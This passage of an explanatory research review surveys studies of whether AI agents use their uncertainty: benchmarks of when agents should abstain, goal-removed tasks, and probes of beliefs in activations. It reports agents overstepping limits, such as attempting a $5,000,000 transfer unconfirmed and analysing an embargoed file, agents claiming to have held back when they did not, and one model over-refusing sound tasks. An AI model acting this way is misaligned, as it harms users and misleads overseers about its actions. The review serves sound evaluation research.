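These totals assume that the builder makes no other mistakes and knows from the start which speaker is which. In practice, it has to use the feedback after each structure to learn to tell the speakers apart.

Bila and colleagues first had GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 rate their confidence in each structure instead of asking questions. All three were less confident about Lisa's incomplete instructions than about Pia's. But when the models could ask questions, their questions did not follow the same pattern. Some models asked too often regardless of who was speaking, and others guessed when they should have asked.

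This comes closer than the split instructions to showing that a model has uncertainty it does not use. But the ratings and the questions came from separate sessions, so a model that doubted Lisa in one may not have doubted her in the other. Asking every speaker is also a different fault from discarding uncertainty, because the model responds to the gap in the instruction but ignores what it has learned about the speaker. In a pilot where asking questions carried no penalty, models asked about almost every incomplete instruction, so they could evidently detect the gaps.

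The change of speaker is a concept shift, in the terminology used earlier, because the same words now call for a different structure. A builder that meets Pia first has to stop relying on a guess that has worked every time so far.

### Agents that should have stopped

A wrong guess does more damage when the model can send emails, delete files or move money. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents hold back when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. One task in each pair is sound, and the other differs by a single change that makes it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail, a contradiction, a broken tool or a confidentiality notice. To pass the second task, the agent must refuse or ask for clarification, and must not take the action.

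The main score is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both tasks right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, so the test doesn't reward timidity, whereas Lavaland did.

Across 17 models, the average score was 45.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 59.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 was level with it at 59.4%, and GPT-4o came last with 33.0%. The agents passed 80.6% of the sound tasks but only 59.1% of those that called for restraint. Pooling all the runs in which an agent should have held back gives this breakdown:

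| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Held back but said nothing about it | 17.8% |
| Went ahead without objecting | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

Some problems became visible only when the agent used a tool. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent carried on after the evidence had appeared in a tool's output. Liu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents mostly fail to act on problems they are aware of. But evidence can appear in a model's input without the model recognising what it means. In one task, location records put a walker in two places about 7 kilometres apart within ten minutes, and none of the models tested mentioned it. Such a run would count as one in which the agent observed the problem, although nothing suggests the agent was in doubt.

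In a clearer case, GPT-5.4 wrote that a file was "confidential/embargoed" and then analysed it for the user anyway. It had identified the reason to stop but gave it too little weight, or none. Determining whether it had already settled on an action when it wrote the comment would require measurements inside the model.

An experiment with prompts suggests that the agent's tendency to act by default explains a good deal. Liu, Zhang and colleagues added a sentence to the agent's instructions allowing it to ask or decline if an important detail is unclear. A stronger version listed checks to make and required the agent to stop if any failed. The table shows the share of pairs that each model got right.

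| Model | No added sentence | Mild version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.1% | 55.6% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1% | 55.5% | 51.2% |

The mild sentence contains no information about any particular task, so if it helps a model stop in the right places, the model must already have been able to detect some of the problems. Claude Opus 4.7 was already cautious, and the added sentences made it refuse too many sound tasks.

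Liu, Zhang and colleagues also used signal detection theory to separate how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of task from how readily it acts. DeepSeek V4 Pro distinguished them about as well as its predecessor, V3.2, but was more inclined to act. They note that training that rewards action would produce this pattern. An agent trained that way may still have its uncertainty but little incentive to use it.

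The test compares sound and unsound versions of a task, not training conditions with new ones, so it involves no measured distribution shift.

### Harmless by luck, or by design?

Some of the unsound tasks contain a verb with several meanings. "Finalize" could mean saving a document or sending it, "reconcile" could mean reporting a discrepancy or placing an order to fix it, and "clear" could mean archiving, deleting or publishing. The models averaged 39% on pairs in this category. Annotators picked five cases for closer study, and no model pointed out the ambiguity in any of them.

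Several of these runs ended harmlessly. Claude Opus 4.7 took "finalize" to mean save, and GPT-4o treated "reconcile" as a request for a report. Liu, Zhang and colleagues call this "safety-by-luck", because the models did not detect the ambiguity and happened to act on the safer meaning.

An agent's behaviour alone cannot establish that it considered only one meaning of an instruction. Suppose it gives "send" a probability of 0.7 and "save" 0.3. If sending a draft by mistake carries a loss of 100 and saving one that the user wanted sent carries a loss of 1, the expected loss is 30 for sending and 0.7 for saving. An agent that keeps its uncertainty would therefore save the draft, even though "send" is more probable. It ought to tell the user what it has done, but its silence would not prove that it had ignored the other meaning.

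When asked to transfer $5,000,000 from a personal bank account, three models attempted the transfer without asking for confirmation. It failed only because the simulated account held too little money. In another task, Claude Opus 4.7 cleared a usage history before establishing what "clear" meant. It then asked about two other items only because it could not find them.

### When people disagree about the word itself

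A user who writes "finalize" knows what they mean by it, so a model could resolve the ambiguity by asking. But people may disagree about contested terms such as "harassment" or "qualified" even when they have all the facts. In March 2026, researchers used the name *ambiguity collapse* for the worry that language models settle the meaning of such terms where people would leave it open. They concede that choosing one reading is often necessary.

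For example, a moderator has to remove a post or leave it up. If 55% of careful readers would call a certain kind of post harassment and 45% would not, different moderators will treat such posts differently, and the people affected can argue about the rule. A single model may remove all such posts. Each removal could be defensible, but nobody could tell from the decisions that opinion was almost evenly divided.

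This is only loosely a case of discarded residual uncertainty. The 45% is not the probability of a hidden fact that more evidence would reveal, and an agent that kept track of it might still remove the post. Keeping track of it could still change what else the agent does, for example by leading it to report that the case was close or pass it to a person. The worry also does not depend on distribution shift, since a model could settle the meaning of a contested term the same way in training and in use.

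### A task that reads "xxxx"

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed the user's goal altogether. They took 400 moments from the middle of text simulations of household tasks, science experiments and online shopping trips, and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The agent still had its earlier actions, its current surroundings and a list of possible actions. The prompt explicitly allowed it to ask a question instead of acting. The table shows how often five models acted anyway.

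| Model | Household | Science | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |

The July 2026 version of GPT-5.6-Sol still tended to proceed without a readable goal, though how often it did so depended heavily on context. In the household tasks, it acted 99.7% of the time when recent events suggested a next step, such as opening a safe after carrying a phone to it, but 28.9% of the time when it still had to choose an object or a destination.

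Continuing without a stated goal is sometimes sensible. Opening the safe may be useful whatever the goal, and the agent can close it again. The earlier actions are also evidence of the goal, because they came from runs in which the agent had a real task. In a task about buying curtains, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that the goal was missing, but that the required colour must be grey because it had just selected grey ("otherwise why click it?"), and then bought the curtains. Inferring the colour this way is reasonable, but whether the purchase was correct also depended on requirements that the history might not reveal.

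The shopping results are therefore the most troubling. In 920 of its 960 actions there, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash explicitly stated that it lacked the user's requirements. Another language model classified all 920 as depending on those requirements. DeepSeek could evidently express the uncertainty, but it acted without resolving it. GPT-5.6-Sol mentioned missing information in fewer than 3% of its actions in each environment, but it returned so little of its reasoning that this low rate is hard to interpret.

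### Learning to follow the context

Liu, Lin and colleagues suspect that training on demonstrations encourages this. In demonstrations, the task and the context usually point to the same next action, so a model can predict the action from the context and hardly use the task. The CoinRun agents learned to go right in a similar situation.

To test this, the researchers trained models on demonstrations with complete task descriptions. They then kept the context fixed and substituted a task for which the recorded action was wrong. For example, the demonstration might select blue on a product page when the new task is to select red. In most settings, models became more likely to repeat the recorded action as training progressed. One model correctly restated that it should put two phones in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

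This is a clearer test of distribution shift than the "xxxx" experiment, because it breaks a link between task and context that held throughout training. It also suggests that discarded uncertainty did not cause the agent's error. The new task makes clear what the user wants, so the agent errs because its action depends too little on the task.

Their remedy, called TPNLL, makes the model's predictions depend more on the task. For each demonstrated response, it calculates the model's average prediction error L under the right task and under a similar but different one, and takes the ratio

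ρ = L(different task) / L(right task).

A high ratio means that the response is much easier to predict when the model has the right task. With ρ₀ as the ratio before training, TPNLL adds a penalty of

0.3 × max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ).

Suppose the errors start at 1.0 and 0.5, a ratio of 2. If training reduces them to 0.12 and 0.10, the model predicts the response better under both tasks, but the ratio drops to 1.2. The penalty is then 0.3 × log(2/1.2), or about 0.15.

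TPNLL raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average success from 42.5% to 47.6% on kinds of tasks and products left out of training. Two other models gained 5.5 and 3.3 points. The gain disappeared when the comparison tasks were random instead of similar, perhaps because the demonstrated response was already unlikely under an unrelated task. As with minimax regret training, the agents became more robust without keeping track of several goals.

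## Beliefs and action inside a language model agent

Unlike DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in the shopping tests, an agent may guess without mentioning what it does not know. Its network may not represent the alternatives, like the CoinRun agent whose features seemed to lack the coin, or it may represent them without using them to choose an action. Both cases can produce the same behaviour, so researchers have to examine the network to distinguish them.

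### Reading a belief from activations

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which each layer recalculates in turn. To look for a belief, researchers run the model in many situations whose true state they know and record the activations. They then train a *probe*, a small separate predictor, to infer the state from the activations, and test it on new situations. If the probe assigns a probability of 0.2 to "pedestrian" and 0.8 to "shadow", researchers use those probabilities as an estimate of the model's belief.

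A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Researchers train the probe to find the state, so it can exploit traces that have no effect on the network's output. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) could often recover correct beliefs even from untrained networks with random weights. Such a network gives almost every history its own pattern of activity, and a flexible predictor can itself calculate the belief from that pattern.

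One safeguard is to give an equally simple predictor the raw facts and see whether it does as well as the probe. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) did this in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* for language models playing games against opponents with hidden strategies. The raw facts were nearly enough for the simple predictor to estimate how often an opponent chose each action, which takes little more than counting. But they were almost useless to it for identifying the opponent's type, which a linear probe could read from the language model's activations, so the language model must have done some of that inference itself.

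### Networks that learn to be uncertain

Networks can learn to carry full beliefs when training rewards it. Mikulik and colleagues trained networks with memory on 14 small tasks, ten about prediction and four about choosing between two slot machines. In each episode, the network had 20 steps to learn about a new hidden quantity, such as the bias of a coin. Training across many such episodes is called *meta-training*.

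If every bias is equally likely and the first toss comes up heads, Bayes' rule gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss. The single most likely bias is 1, so a plug-in predictor, which uses only that bias, gives heads a probability of 1. The tasks scored predictions by the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so this predictor would incur an infinite loss if the next toss came up tails. Training therefore strongly favors networks that account for the other biases.

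The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the best possible Bayesian agents. To compare how the two worked inside, Mikulik and colleagues learned a mapping from the network's internal states to the Bayesian agent's states, and the mapped states produced nearly the same outputs. The reverse mapping was less accurate, probably because the networks kept distinctions that do not matter. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads justify the same belief, but a network may store them differently.

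Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can also acquire beliefs by learning to predict the next symbol. If a sequence comes from a process with three hidden states, a belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that sum to one, and it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The point is at a corner when the state is certain and at the centre when all three states are equally likely. Each new symbol moves the point, and the points reached by all possible sequences form a pattern called the *belief-state geometry*. For one such process the pattern is a fractal, which repeats itself at ever smaller scales. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that a linear probe recovered nearly the same fractal from a transformer's activations. A network that stored only its best guess would have produced three clusters.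 *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that such patterns also appear in recurrent networks, an older design with built-in memory.

Those sequences were artificial. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a model trained on text closer to ordinary language, with a hidden state that moved among eight possibilities. A linear probe could read the model's belief about that state, which was a noisier version of the ideal observer's. A control model that had seen the same eight states, but had not learned how one leads to the next, did only slightly worse. Much of the apparent belief may therefore come from recognising the current state after enough text, when little uncertainty is left.

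### Beliefs outside the training distribution

A meta-trained network learns to update its beliefs for the kinds of task it was trained on. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which capable transformers matched Bayesian predictions across the families of functions in their training, but not outside those families.

Even a longer input can change the rule. *Universal priors* (2026) finds that a transformer comes close to the correct Bayesian estimate under its training conditions. Beyond its training length, it behaves as if it were using

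p(θ | x) ∝ p(x | θ)^α p(θ),

where θ is the hidden quantity, x the evidence and α a number that Bayes' rule sets to 1. With α = 0.5, for example, 40 coin tosses would move the belief only as far as 20 should. Such an agent has too much residual uncertainty, so its problem is the opposite of the plug-in agent's.

Some shifts are harmless. Ma and Wang (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove that a pretrained transformer can learn new tasks at the best possible rate even if the mix of tasks changes, as long as the change stays within a fixed bound. Their measure of this change becomes infinite when the new mix includes tasks that training could never have produced, so the result covers rare tasks becoming common but not entirely new tasks.

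In such a task the agent may not detect that its beliefs are unreliable. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if they knew exactly how uncertain to be. It proposes changing meta-training so that agents act differently when they detect that they lack knowledge.

Better beliefs may still help under a mild shift. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) compared two agents with nearly the same network. One learned only from reward, while the other also trained its memory to predict the next observation and reward. The second agent's internal states came closer to correct beliefs. They trained both agents on a version of the tiger puzzle in which the tiger can move and listening correctly locates it 70% of the time, then tested them with 80% accuracy.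 The predictive agent scored −15.9 on average and the reward-only agent −25.6. The reward-only agent was already behind on the harder training version, so the two were not matched before the shift.

Another of their tasks separates gathering information from using it. One of ten slot machines pays 5 and the rest pay 1. An eleventh pays at most 1, but the size of its payment identifies the best machine. The reward-only agent learned to play the eleventh machine first, but then did not consistently play the machine it identified.

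### Splitting regret in two

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well a language model's actions fit its decoded beliefs. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, is an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. It had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a nine-by-nine grid. Before each move, it received the grid as text. They recorded 200 runs with 3,194 decisions.

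Probes estimated the agent's belief about its position, the key and the door. Okcu and colleagues inferred what the agent wanted from its own moves, by finding the values for each state that made those moves most probable. Write V(s, a) for the value of where action a leads from state s, and c for the action the agent chose. With averages taken over the decoded belief, the expected regret is

E[max over a of V(s, a)] − E[V(s, c)],

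and it is the sum of two parts:

- **Belief-action gap:** R = max over a of E[V(s, a)] − E[V(s, c)]. This is how much worse the chosen action is than the best action given the same belief.
- **Value of perfect state information:** I = E[max over a of V(s, a)] − max over a of E[V(s, a)]. This is the earlier value of information formula, for an observation that reveals the state.

Suppose the belief gives cell A a probability of 0.7 and cell B 0.3.

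| Move | Value in cell A | Value in cell B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 10 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Right | 2 | 10 | 4.4 |
| Best move once the cell is known | 10 | 10 | 10.0 |

If the agent goes right, the belief-action gap is 7 − 4.4 = 2.6 and the value of perfect information is 10 − 7 = 3, for a total regret of 5.6. If it goes up, the gap is zero, so the total regret is 3. The car that drove on despite a 0.2 probability of a pedestrian had a gap of 19 and a value of perfect information of 0.8.

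Okcu and colleagues calculated these quantities twice for each decision, once for a move the model had to name immediately and once for the move it made after reasoning.

| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect state information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Spread of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

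After reasoning, the agent's moves fitted its decoded beliefs better, although those beliefs were more spread out. The same pattern appeared in states the probes had not been trained on, where the gap between moves and beliefs fell from 0.316 to 0.199. Reasoning therefore seems to have improved the agent's choice of action without sharpening its estimate of the state.

Okcu and colleagues did not test distribution shift. The prompt showed the agent the full grid and its place in it, so the agent had no real uncertainty about its position to keep or discard. The spread in the decoded belief may largely reflect how hard the position was to read from the activations at that moment. On new states, the probe placed the agent within one cell of its true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards. By then, the activations may have been mostly about the next move.

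Part of the fall in the gap may also come from the inferred values fitting the agent better after reasoning. If the values describe the agent's preferences badly, its moves will look inconsistent with them. The values predicted 29.2% of the agent's moves on new states before reasoning, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and 45.2% afterwards.

Other evidence for a gap does not depend on that comparison. In a separate test with a four-room grid, the same method predicted the agent's own moves with 45.4% accuracy when trained on those moves, and the best moves with 96.0% accuracy when trained on those. The activations therefore reflected the best move much more clearly than the agent's behaviour did. In three cases, the model's answer correctly identified a wall blocking the way, but its move was into that wall.

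### When the agent settles on a move

To find out when the agent settled on a move, Okcu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and forced it to name one. They defined the *commitment point* as the earliest point after which its preferred move never changed. Across 1,276 decisions, the typical commitment point came 49% of the way through the reasoning. The average probability of the move it finally made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter.

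This kind of commitment can be identified only in hindsight. The preferred move changed six times on average before the agent settled. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the agent had a 9% chance of later switching away from it, at least temporarily.

The agent's reported uncertainty fell slightly near the commitment point. In 45 decisions, Okcu and colleagues repeatedly asked it six questions about the current state, such as whether it had the key. The average entropy of its answers fell from 0.392 to 0.336 bits, roughly the difference between 92% and 94% confidence on a yes-or-no question. The accuracy of the answers hardly changed, from 82.8% to 83.0%. The decoded beliefs, by contrast, became more spread out between the start and end of reasoning. Both results can be right, because asking a question may bring up information that the agent was not using to choose its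 move.

The preferred move changed 682 times in these decisions, but only 14 of those changes coincided with at least one of the six answers becoming correct or incorrect. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct.

Some other models also settle on an answer before they stop reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that probes can detect this commitment point from activations in several model families, so the reasoning can be cut short. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), however, found that models doing arithmetic usually reached a stable correct answer only near the end. An answer counted as stable only if no later answer was wrong. The paper also notes that information a probe can read is not necessarily an answer the model has settled on.

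### Changing the text and changing the activations

Okcu and colleagues then tested what could change the agent's move. They paired the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. The agent gave a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67 to the move that reasoning had led to, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move originally made on that grid.

Adding a single sentence that claimed the agent's second choice was correct was often enough to make it switch. The agent switched every time if its eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. The agent could therefore still revise a settled preference. However, the added claim gave it an answer rather than evidence for one, so an agent that had forgotten every alternative could also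 have followed it.

Editing activations worked much less well. A probe could predict how decided the agent was from the activations for its last few words of reasoning. Pushing those activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push of the same size. Replacing them with activations from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases. Other edits might control the move better.

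### When the state really is hidden

Sobotka and colleagues studied games with uncertainty that the grid lacked. Three language models, including gpt-oss-20b, played games against opponents with unknown strategies, a poker game with hidden cards, and a word game in which one player has a secret role. The probes identified the hidden facts more accurately than the models' statements did in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder kind of probe.

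Choosing the best action for the decoded belief would have raised the models' payoffs in about 95% of games. That suggests the models weren't using useful information, but some of the gain may be unrelated to beliefs. In the paper's sample game, one of the two actions has a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. If payoffs are drawn at random, this is true of about half of two-action games, and an agent can play them perfectly without any belief about its opponent.

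The agents' beliefs also deteriorated. The agents gave too much weight to the first and latest observations, and over long games their updates moved away from Bayes' rule. Adding the decoded beliefs to the prompt did not reliably improve play. The agents therefore had trouble both forming beliefs and acting on them.

Models can also fail to act on their own explanations. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a test in which models had to calculate a score for each of several slot machines, with a bonus for machines they had rarely tried, and then play the one with the highest score. They identified the right machine in 89% of their explanations but often failed to play it.

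*Belief-State Engine* (2026) notes that a language model can act differently on two histories that justify the same belief just because they are worded differently. It proposes calculating the belief outside the language model and giving the model only that belief for each decision. Equivalent histories then produce the same prompt, but the calculation needs a model of the environment, which designers may not have for unfamiliar conditions.

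### Similar runs and early commitment

An agent that searches for evidence can commit before it has seen enough. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of this in Llama-3.1-70B. They ran the model ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching documents, and measured how similar its activations were across the runs for each question at the fourth step. They call high similarity *representational commitment*, but similarity across runs does not by itself show that any single run has given up its alternatives.

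On questions where the runs had more similar activations, the number of steps varied less between runs, with a correlation of −0.35. This result held after correcting for the 55 combinations of step and layer tested, and two other models showed the same pattern. But runs that read the same documents should have similar activations and behave similarly. Overlap in the retrieved text predicted the variation better, with a correlation of −0.63, and controlling for it removed the link with activations. There was also no link on the hard questions, and activations were about as similar among runs that agreed on a wrong answer as among runs that were right.

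Mehta and Datta then tried to make the agent commit by telling it, after the third step, to commit to a reasoning strategy before continuing. For comparison, they added neutral text of the same length or nothing. Variation here is the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by its mean.

| Text added | Variation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Neutral filler | 0.132 | 90.2% |
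| Instruction to commit | 0.095 | 90.8% |

The instruction reduced variation by 28% relative to the filler, and this difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.003). The 15% reduction relative to the ordinary agent was not significant after correction (p = 0.088). More than half of the difference from the filler arose because variation was higher with filler than with no added text, although that increase was not significant either. The instruction did not improve accuracy.

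None of this shows that the agents committed *prematurely*. Showing that would require a run in which an agent saw evidence against its interpretation and ignored it, and Mehta and Datta did not directly observe one.

### Losing the habit of using evidence

Training can make an agent rely less on what it finds out. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to solve problems by asking questions, with rewards based only on the outcome. A good question earns credit only if the agent uses the answer. An agent that uses answers badly therefore gets little reward for asking good questions, and if it doesn't ask them, it gets little practice in using answers.

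One of their tasks was to diagnose a simulated patient. When the researchers replaced all the patient's replies with "Unknown", the untrained model's score fell from 41.25 to 30.50, while the trained model's fell only from 61.00 to 55.50. Training raised the score but made it depend less on the patient's answers. The trained model also stuck to its first judgement more often, with a consistency score of 92.8 compared with 78.7. Some of that may be justified, since a model with better first judgements has less to revise. Giving more credit to steps that obtained or used new information improved final performance by up to 60 points across their tasks.

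Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, studied how an agent can lose this behaviour after learning it. In his experiment, a small network sees a signal, 0 or 1, then has to get through a delay with distractions. At the end it sees the same final screen in every episode and must choose the action that matches the signal. Galozy measures how much the signal still affects that choice by

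d = Σ |π(a | signal 0) − π(a | signal 1)|, summed over actions a,

where π gives the action probabilities on the final screen. The distance d is 2 if the agent always acts differently after the two signals and 0 if it ignores them.

Averaging policies can remove this dependence. Suppose one policy goes left after signal 0 and right after signal 1, while another does the reverse. Each policy has a distance of 2. Their average goes left half the time after either signal, so its distance is 0.

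Further training can also weaken it. Galozy first trained networks with both signals equally common until d exceeded 1.90, then made one signal more common and continued training.

| Share of episodes with the common signal | Final distance d |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.94 |
| 90% | 1.85 |
| 95% | 1.74 |
| 98% | 1.37 |

The agents trained at 98% still scored almost perfectly on the common signal but did worse when the researcher reversed the proportions. He also reduced the reward for success between the two stages, but that alone cannot explain the loss, because the agents trained at 60% had the same reduction and kept nearly all of their distance.

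The distance d limits how well an agent can do under such a shift. For the signal it handles worse, the agent chooses the right action with probability at most 1/2 + d/4, a slightly tighter form of a bound that Galozy proves. This limit is 84% for d = 1.37 and 50% for d = 0. An agent that ignores the signal can therefore be right 98% of the time in training and 2% of the time once the proportions reverse.

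This is a small artificial task, but it directly tests the kind of shift in which a rare case becomes common. The distance also began to fall before performance on the reversed mix did, so measuring it could reveal the weakness while the training score still looks normal. Larger networks did not prevent the loss, as the average distance after training at 98% was 1.35 with 32 memory units and 1.27 with 128.
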